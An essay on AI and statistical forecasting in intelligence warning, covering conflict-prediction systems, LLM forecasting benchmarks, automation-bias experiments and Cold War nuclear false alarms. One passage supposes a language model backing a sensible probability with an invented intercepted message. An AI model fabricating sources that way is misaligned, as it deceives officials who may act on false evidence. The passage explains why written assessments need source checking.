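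Meehl himself described the main exception. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. This is justified because the injury is nearly certain, is almost enough by itself to rule out the trip, and is missing from the formula.

An analyst who wants to overrule the border software on these grounds needs a similarly decisive fact. The annual September exercise doesn't qualify, because it could be cover for an attack. A reliable report that the division handed in its ammunition last week would come much closer. Such facts are probably more common in intelligence than in a hospital, because analysts may see secret reporting that hasn't been entered into the software. But experts also tend to see such exceptions where there are none, so an analyst's claim to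 have information the software lacks isn't enough on its own.

### Forecasting attacks and wars

Raven Sentry is the best-known example of attack prediction in a war. American intelligence officers in Afghanistan developed it with outside engineers to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff there, described it in the US Army's journal *Parameters* in 2024. The system used unclassified data, including records of past attacks, weather, important dates, news, social media and commercial satellite images. Spahr reported that by October 2020 it was about 70 per cent accurate, which was comparable with human analysts, and that it worked much faster than they did. The project ended with the American withdrawal in 2021.

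The 70 per cent figure apparently means that an attack followed about seven in ten of the system's strongest warnings. If those warnings carried a probability of 80 or 90 per cent, the system was somewhat overconfident. More importantly, the figure leaves out attacks for which the system gave no warning. If 70 out of 100 strong warnings came true, the reported accuracy would be the same whether the system missed 30 of 100 attacks or 930 of 1,000. The figure also leaves out how often attacks normally happened in the places the system flagged. And if troops reinforced a town after a warning and the insurgents stayed away, a useful warning would have counted as a false alarm.

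Still, 70 per cent is far above the 8 per cent in the border example, and much of the difference must come from the setting. Attacks in Afghanistan were frequent and many resembled earlier ones, so the base rate was high and the software had plenty of data to learn from. The result is good evidence that software can predict the next attack in an ongoing insurgency, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the first day of a war.

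The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflict each month for up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. This is a fairly easy test because wars tend to continue, so the previous year's list would also get many of the countries right.

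A harder test is to compare forecasts with the assumption that nothing will change. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier competition in which teams predicted changes in the number of conflict deaths. Most of the models did worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places, where a warning would be most useful. Such outbreaks are hard to learn to predict because 87 per cent of country-months have no conflict deaths, rising to 99 per cent of monthly records when the data are divided into map squares about 55 kilometres across.

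Single-number forecasts can also obscure a warning. A 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths gives an average of 1.2, which could be mistaken for a forecast of a quiet month. The organisers therefore asked the 13 teams in the newer challenge to submit a range of possible outcomes. Averages can mislead in a large war too. VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, less than half the 59,600 that had been recorded for 2025 when PRIO published the forecast. The model allows for the possibility that the war ends, so its central figure may be well below the number of deaths if the fighting continues. PRIO says the forecasts tend to be too low.

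Forecasting models can also predict too much violence in particular places. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only 7 squares reached that level. A different model, ShapeFinder, predicted 8. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses this case to argue that VIEWS tends to spread last year's violence into neighbouring areas in its forecasts. This is one example, chosen to illustrate the fault, but an analyst who knew why the violence had not spread could have had a good reason to disagree with the VIEWS map.

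### Language models against expert forecasters

ForecastBench is a continuing test of AI forecasting that uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, compared people and models on 200 questions. "Superforecasters", experts whose past predictions were exceptionally accurate, clearly beat the best language model.

The gap later shrank to 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July 2026 the institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. According to the institute's *AI models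 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, many AI systems now probably beat superforecasters on "dataset questions", which come from regularly updated records such as share prices or counts of conflict events. Cassi's system also ranked slightly above superforecasters on "market questions", which come from public forecasting sites and more often require judgement about one-off events.

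The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with systems that answered other questions later. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating normally improve their accuracy. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair, particularly for intelligence, where teams also produce the assessments.

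A competition on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by using current human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so choosing the bots carefully also mattered.

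Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says language models are now close to matching the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but other evidence also shows that the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on public questions with clear answers. They are very likely better than most people.

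Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two older language models whether conflict deaths in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level in the next month. In the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event, Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rise in all 210 cases. In the four countries with the most coverage per event, GPT-4o never predicted a rise, so it missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. A simple statistical formula that used eleven figures about recent violence and no country names caught all five but also raised 17 false alarms.

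Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting. That seems right for the main test, but the models had little else to go on because they were given only a country's name and a date. More worryingly, their overall results got worse when Nemkova added a three-month trend in violent events, although the formula still had more detailed data. Both models date from 2024 and neither could search for news, so the study is weak evidence about today's best systems. Its results are still a good reason to check whether a model's warnings about a country ever change.

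### What remains of the sceptics' case

Sceptics in the intelligence profession argue that no amount of data will let a machine foresee an unprecedented event, and that foreseeing such events is the purpose of intelligence. The market questions weaken the absolute version of this claim, because AI systems now do well on some one-off events that have no clear set of past cases to count. Those events may not be very novel, however. Good Judgment points out that the examples included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The new conflicts that VIEWS competitors had difficulty with are closer to the kind of event the sceptics mean.

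People also struggle with unprecedented events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are a handful of famous problems in mathematics, and AI then solved one. One unlikely event proves little, but Alexander says both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. When a situation is new, agencies therefore have as much reason to distrust a confident analyst as a confident machine.

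A related objection is that most machine-learning models become less accurate over time as data shifts. Systems that search for current information should lose less accuracy than a classifier with fixed training data. But greater capability doesn't always improve forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models a series of past figures and asked for a range of future values. The more capable models made worse long-range forecasts when growth was accelerating and might suddenly stop, because they recognised the acceleration and extended it too far.

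In records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, the more capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead but worse at forecasting sixteen weeks ahead. Telling the models what the figures represented helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation. Opus 4.6's output mentioned that Brazil's inflation in the 1980s might stabilise, but its central estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. Yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem. In a simulated strategy game, the same models that got worse at forecasting ranges got better Brier scores on those questions.

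When refugee numbers, artillery fire or troop movements have been growing faster each week, a machine forecast would tend to exaggerate how far the growth could go, producing false alarms more often than misses. When growth was steady, the more capable models made better forecasts even if a crash followed, so the possibility that a trend will break is too general a reason to dismiss their forecasts.

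None of these results cover enemy deception. Nobody tries to fool ForecastBench entrants about measles or share prices, but an intelligence agency has opponents who hide real preparations and plant false ones. Country A could park vehicles in the open every month until the software treats them as normal. The analyst would get used to them too, so deception doesn't automatically favour the human. However, an enemy that can obtain the same commercial model can privately test thousands of false reports on it and keep the ones that work, which it can't do with an analyst. If every agency uses that model, one successful trick could mislead them all at once.

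Forecasting scores are least useful for answering the objection that language models fabricate content, because they grade only the probability. A model could put the chance of an attack at a sensible 15 per cent and support it with an intercepted message that never existed. The fabrication wouldn't change its Brier score, but an official might act on the message. Good scores do suggest that invented facts aren't ruining the forecasts, at least on public questions, but someone still has to check each source in a written assessment.

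### From public questions to secret ones

Public questions often come with a good forecast supplied. Many ForecastBench market questions, for example, show forecasters the current betting price, which combines the opinions of many people. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August 2026 and, after allowing for the large number of tests, found that none had reliably beaten the price it was shown. An earlier Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which is close to copying.

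The same dependence appeared when the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reported that the system matched the market and that its explanation for one decision included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". No such market exists for whether a particular general has received secret orders. An AI system that performs well by finding and weighing other people's forecasts would lose much of that advantage on a classified question, where it would have to judge a few conflicting reports for itself. Public scores give little idea of how well it would do that.

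Public information is also uneven across countries. Nemkova counted 0.29 English-language news articles for each violent event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel. Language models are trained largely on public text, so they probably have the least information about the places where secret reporting adds most. Access to classified files would narrow the gap and might even give a model an advantage over an analyst who doesn't have time to read them all, but public tournaments can't test this.

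Intelligence offices also answer kinds of question that the tournaments mostly leave out. Of the 3,881 judgements that Mandel and Barnes collected, a quarter explained past or current events, and 15 per cent were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Mandel and Barnes scored neither kind. Conditional forecasts matter a good deal to decision-makers, who may want to know what country A will do if country B raises its alert. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he consulted thought the systems were still behind superforecasters.

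The published scores can't be compared directly. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, and Grok 4.20, a leading language model in late 2025, scored 0.102 on ForecastBench, but Brier scores depend heavily on how difficult the questions are, and the two sets of questions were entirely different. The Canadian analysts also wrote their own questions and had secret reports and help from managers and colleagues. None of the studies gave an analyst and a machine the same classified question and the same evidence. An agency therefore can't tell from these figures whether to believe the analyst or the machine about country A. To find out, it would need to run that test and keep the results.

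## Why people accept a machine's output when it is wrong

Without a record of how often the machine and the analyst have been right, an agency has to rely on its staff to notice when the machine is wrong. People are often bad at this, even when the evidence against the machine is on their screen.

People who rely on a machine can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output. For example, the border software might mistake a convoy of combine harvesters for armoured vehicles, and the analyst might pass on the alarm without opening the image. In an error of omission, a person misses a threat because the machine gave no alarm. Country A's division might move out at night under cloud without the software detecting it, and the analyst might not read the reports of cancelled leave.

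A wrong alarm leaves a record that someone can check later. When an analyst doesn't look because the software gave no warning, usually nobody finds out unless an attack follows. Such omissions are therefore harder to study and correct, and most of the recent experiments deal only with commissions.

### The flight-simulator experiment

Much of this research goes back to a 1999 paper by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

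Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those who didn't, because it helped with the other 88 events. An agency that knew only the 65 per cent figure might remove a tool that was doing more good than harm.

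The same trade-off could arise at the border. In the earlier example, the software missed 10 attacks in 100, and an analyst working independently predicted 8 of those 10. If the analyst watched less closely, and detection fell in the same proportion as the students' did when theirs dropped from 97 to 59 per cent, the analyst would predict only about 5 of the 10. Together they would miss 5 attacks in 100 instead of 2, still far fewer than the 20 that the analyst would miss alone. But all five would be attacks that the software can't detect, and an enemy that knows what the software looks for can try to plan such an attack.

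Professional pilots made similar mistakes in simulated flights, where nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning (Aviation Today, 2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" supporting signs that had never appeared. Asking analysts is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check alarms, and a log of which images they opened would be better evidence.

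The simulator was an unusually clean test because the students had gauges that were always right, whereas analysts have no equivalent. An analyst who forwards a wrong alarm after comparing it with two ambiguous human reports may have made a reasonable decision, and calling that automation bias would be unfair. Checking an alarm also takes much longer than glancing at a dial, which probably makes analysts more likely to skip the check.

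### Why people skip the check

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. In *Bias in the loop*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task, and the experimenters varied how much work a correction required. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. If an analyst can accept a machine warning with one click but has to write a justification to reject it, the process favours acceptance.

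Belief in the machine's superiority only partly explains why people accept its errors. Students in Skitka's study underrated the aid, judging on average that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions did tend to follow fewer of them.

Shared responsibility seems to matter too. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, though they answered that question after the test, so some may have been making excuses. In another experiment, Skitka gave half of the participants a partner who also had to monitor the instruments, but this made no difference to either kind of error. People tend to make less effort in a group, and many people work on an intelligence report. The analyst may assume that the engineers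 tested the software, and the supervisor may assume that the analyst looked at the image.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept a machine's wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes from earlier research that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. Someone with ten minutes left could plausibly accept the machine's answer to save time, or ignore it because reading it takes time.

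A machine's accuracy can also make people careless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, because checking a tool that is nearly always right rarely uncovers a mistake. If an agency improves its software, its analysts may miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

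Analysts using the border software could develop two opposite habits. Eleven of every twelve alarms are false, so they would learn to doubt the alarms. But when there is no alarm, an attack is almost never coming, so they would also learn to stop looking. The second habit is more dangerous, and nobody would notice it forming.

Skitka also examined whether people who accept a wrong output have dismissed the contrary evidence or never looked at it. Seventy students imagined flying a damaged aircraft whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while the gauges indicated a fault in the other. Each question stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer, and they generally went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka infers that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them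 and preferred the aid. That is fairly encouraging, since it should be easier to get people to look at evidence than to change how they weigh it. But choosing on paper, with both reliabilities printed in the question, is much easier than an analyst's task.

Some over-reliance comes from an organisation's rules rather than from psychological bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that when procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior officials. Training on automation bias would not help an analyst who forwards every alarm because the rules require it.

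### Nine thousand people identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it in a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States.

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, each giving them 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features obscured. In most test rounds they then received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

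People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, using a quiz and questions about familiarity and practical experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time after advice from the AI. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

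According to Horowitz and Kahn, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most have a better idea of when to check its output. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The curve alone doesn't establish this, because it counts every switch after AI advice, including helpful switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. The top of the curve is also less certain than the middle, because few participants knew much about AI; only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

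Self-confidence also affected how often participants switched after AI advice. Those with a perfect practice score switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice round wrong. This is sensible, since the better performers had less to gain from advice. People who trusted AI more were substantially more likely to switch when the algorithm was well tested, but information about testing had less effect on people who distrusted AI in general. An agency that publishes its software's hit rate may therefore influence mainly analysts who were already willing to use it.

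People switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had more time pressure and also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could spot wrong advice by checking the aircraft against a guide.

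The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Kahn and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how likely people were to follow the advice when it was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and opinions of AI. The estimated chance was 18.2 per cent for the public (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1). None of the other factors made a statistically significant difference.

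Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. The public switched at almost the same rate for both levels of testing, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and making decisions with it, which may explain the difference, although Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove this. The members of the public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But the experiment measured reactions to advice from AI, and those could easily have changed once people had used chatbots.

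The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues report far higher rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 for the public, and conclude that both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. These rates are probably much too high. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 trials with AI advice in total. The analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and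 a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The advice was also right only about half the time, by design. A cadet who ignored all of it would probably have scored better than one who followed all of it, although the cadets could not have known this. The finding about wrong advice is more secure, because cadets could make that error only by giving up a right answer for a wrong one.

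The experiment couldn't measure omissions. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so they had no chance to mistake a lack of advice for a sign that nothing was wrong. The cadets' training is also "probably not representative of the average military right now", Horowitz told Defense One (2026).

### Professionals who distrust the machine

Experiments with working professionals have found more distrust of machine output than the simulator studies would suggest. The security writer Schneier highlighted one of them, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in *AI for Military Support* (2026). It tested how a close replica of a real AI system that recommends targets affected decisions about strikes by 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiment found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

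This result may not carry over to warning. An officer who approves a strike on a machine's recommendation may kill civilians, so fear of being responsible could make the officer reject the target. An analyst risks some embarrassment by passing on a false alarm but may be blamed for a disaster after dismissing a true one, so the same fear could make the analyst accept the machine's warning.

How people respond to a machine also seems to depend on how much authority it has. Whyte, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. When AI had the authority to make decisions, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When AI was only an aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. Asking for more intelligence is often the right response to a doubtful warning, but there may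 not be enough time to do it.

Some people may hardly consider the machine's output. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations in which participants made decisions about lethal force with an AI system's support. The results suggested that people don't always give such a system's data any weight, although most researchers assume they do.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people generally preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. Professional forecasters, whose work is closer to an analyst's, used the algorithm's advice less and were less accurate as a result.

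An agency could easily have both too little and too much trust in machines, sometimes in the same person. An analyst who has followed country A for ten years may ignore a model's probability of an attack, then accept an AI summary of country A's banking system without checking a line of it. Self-confidence predicted less switching in the aircraft experiment, and most analysts are confident about their own subject. If the same pattern holds for them, over-reliance will be most common where analysts know least, which is also where they are least able to catch a mistake.

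### When the machine writes the argument

A language model, unlike a radar alarm, can supply several paragraphs of reasons for its output. A research note in the CIA's journal in June 2026 argued that this could lead analysts to give machine prose too much weight. Its confident language and well-organised arguments resemble an expert's reasoning, and an analyst with a heavy workload may accept it uncritically. The note also warned that a model can influence how analysts frame a problem and steer them towards the most common interpretation. It presented no measurements of how analysts behave to support these arguments.

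Framing is a particular worry because an analyst can't correct it by checking facts. Suppose an analyst asks a model why country A is massing troops, and the model offers three explanations that all assume A's government ordered the build-up. Even if every statement in the answer is accurate, the analyst may never consider that a general is acting without orders.

Research outside intelligence gives the note some support. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also argues that fluent explanations make language models' advice more credible, and it cites a review of about 60 studies which found that users tend to adopt AI advice without checking it adequately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, citing evidence from medical diagnosis and other assisted decisions. It also describes a study in which people who wrote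 with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested. If that happens to analysts who edit AI drafts, they may sincerely agree with a judgement they would not have reached themselves.

According to the same review, the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and there are few long-term studies of how people interact with AI.

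Some of the best recent evidence comes from doctors, who, like intelligence analysts, have to reach judgements from incomplete information. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and optional diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

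Since half of the cases had no added errors, the loss on the other half was probably about twice the average. But every physician in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so the group with errors lost some good advice as well as receiving bad advice. The trial had no group without AI to show how much each contributed. Some of the physicians who were wrong might also have been wrong without AI.

### Training people to expect errors

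The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the errors still harmed their performance. The training may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

Skitka compared different kinds of training in the experiment with partners. Participants who learned only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the 6 wrong ones. Those who learned that they must check followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect.

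Explaining the problem to people worked better than telling them to check, though they still followed more than two in six wrong instructions. None of the training reduced omissions, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. That is a serious gap for a warning office, where a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm. It is understandable, though, since people can verify an instruction on the screen but have nothing to verify when none appears.

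First impressions of a system may matter as much as formal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that early experience with a system strongly affects how people use it later. An agency that introduces software by demonstrating its greatest successes may teach analysts to stop checking its output. The agency could instead include some of the software's worst mistakes in the first week's exercises.

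### Explanations and second opinions

Explanations from the machine have a mixed record of reducing over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. *From Text to Trust* (2025) adds that even with explanations, people's reliance on AI often remains poorly matched to its accuracy.

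Some machine explanations are much easier to check than others. If software counts vehicles at the border and draws a box around each one, an analyst can open the image and see within seconds whether the boxes contain tanks. But if a language model writes three paragraphs about why country A's president wants a war, checking them may take as long as writing a new assessment. The paragraphs might make the conclusion more persuasive without helping the analyst judge whether it is right.

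*Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and that participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. Reducing aversion is useful when the machine is right, but an agency should also test explanations on cases where the machine is wrong, because a feature that made people accept every recommendation would also appear to reduce aversion.

A warning attached to a particular answer may work better than general reasons for caution. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases. ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases contained serious, deliberately inserted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They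 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9.

The rating averaged scores from three language models from different families, so it gave these physicians extra information as well as a reminder to be careful. The trial can't show which of the two helped. An intelligence agency could rely on such a rating only to the extent that the models' errors were independent, because all three might rate a shared error favourably.

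### Accountability and judging first

Making pilots answer for their decisions, one possible remedy for shared responsibility, had no significant effect in the study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. If so, telling other people that they are accountable wouldn't make them behave the same way.

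Accountability could even make things worse if it applies to only one kind of mistake. If analysts must explain every alarm they reject but none that they accept, they have a good reason to accept every alarm.

Another remedy is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. It stops people from starting with the machine's answer and adjusting it too little, which is known as anchoring. It also gives the agency the independent record it needs to avoid double counting.

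Judging before seeing the machine's output may also make results worse. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together made better diagnoses than either did alone, but only when ChatGPT gave the first diagnosis and the doctors gave a second opinion. Results were worse when the doctors went first and ChatGPT reviewed their diagnosis. The two arrangements also changed who was reviewing whom, so the study isn't a clean test of judging first. But it is a good reason to let analysts revise their first judgement after seeing the machine's evidence. Analysts who have committed to an answer in writing may otherwise defend it out of pride.

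Making a judgement before seeing the machine's output also does little to prevent analysts from missing what the machine misses, if they do it only when the machine raises an alarm. They would have to record a judgement on some ordinary days too, before learning whether the software had flagged anything. Doing this every day would use up much of the time the software was meant to save, so an agency might choose days at random.

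A warning office could also test its analysts directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions proposals for "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. The office could add signs of an attack to a training copy of the day's reporting, switch off the corresponding alarm and see who notices them. Like the six unannounced events in Skitka's simulator, this test would let the office count omissions before a real attack revealed them.

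## What happens when experts dismiss or override a machine

Between 1979 and 1983, Soviet and American officers dismissed several computer warnings of nuclear attack, and they were right every time. People often cite these cases as a reason to keep a human in charge of a warning system. Human judgement looks much worse in studies of ordinary overrides in courts and companies, where researchers could count the mistakes.

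### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a screen in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow showed the word "launch". A Soviet satellite had apparently detected a missile leaving the United States. The system then reported four more missiles and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

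According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alert mainly because he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage, since five missiles could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that an alert had to pass 28 or 29 automatic checks, and he doubted that this one could have passed them all in the circumstances. The software had no information about American war plans or its own weaknesses.

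Radar operators told Petrov that they could see no missiles. But ground radar picks up a missile only once it rises above the horizon, minutes after launch, so it would also have shown nothing early in a real attack. The lack of radar detections became strong evidence only as time passed. Petrov told the BBC that he felt relieved after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. Russia Matters reports that investigators eventually traced the alarm to a satellite that had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

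Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. If he thought so at the time, he reported a malfunction with much more certainty than he had. Reporting "five missiles on the satellite, nothing on radar yet" would have been more accurate, but he expected that nobody above him would question a report of an attack. Such a report probably would not have led straight to a launch, because Soviet leaders may well have waited for radar to confirm it.

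His inference from the small number of missiles could also have been wrong. If the United States had begun an attack with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, the screen would have looked much the same.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the number at 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

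The officers knew that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so some were sceptical from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. They could also contact staff at the radar stations, who saw no attack. Six minutes after the warning, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles either, according to another account from the same organisation.

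*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the missile warning came from test data that had entered the live warning computers by mistake. Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

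*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, reconstructs the false alarm of 3 June 1980. At 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display then cleared, and later it showed land-based missiles instead, while the Pentagon's command centre received signs of a submarine attack.

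Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the supposed attack followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. A faulty chip had caused the false warnings. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was randomly turning some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error.

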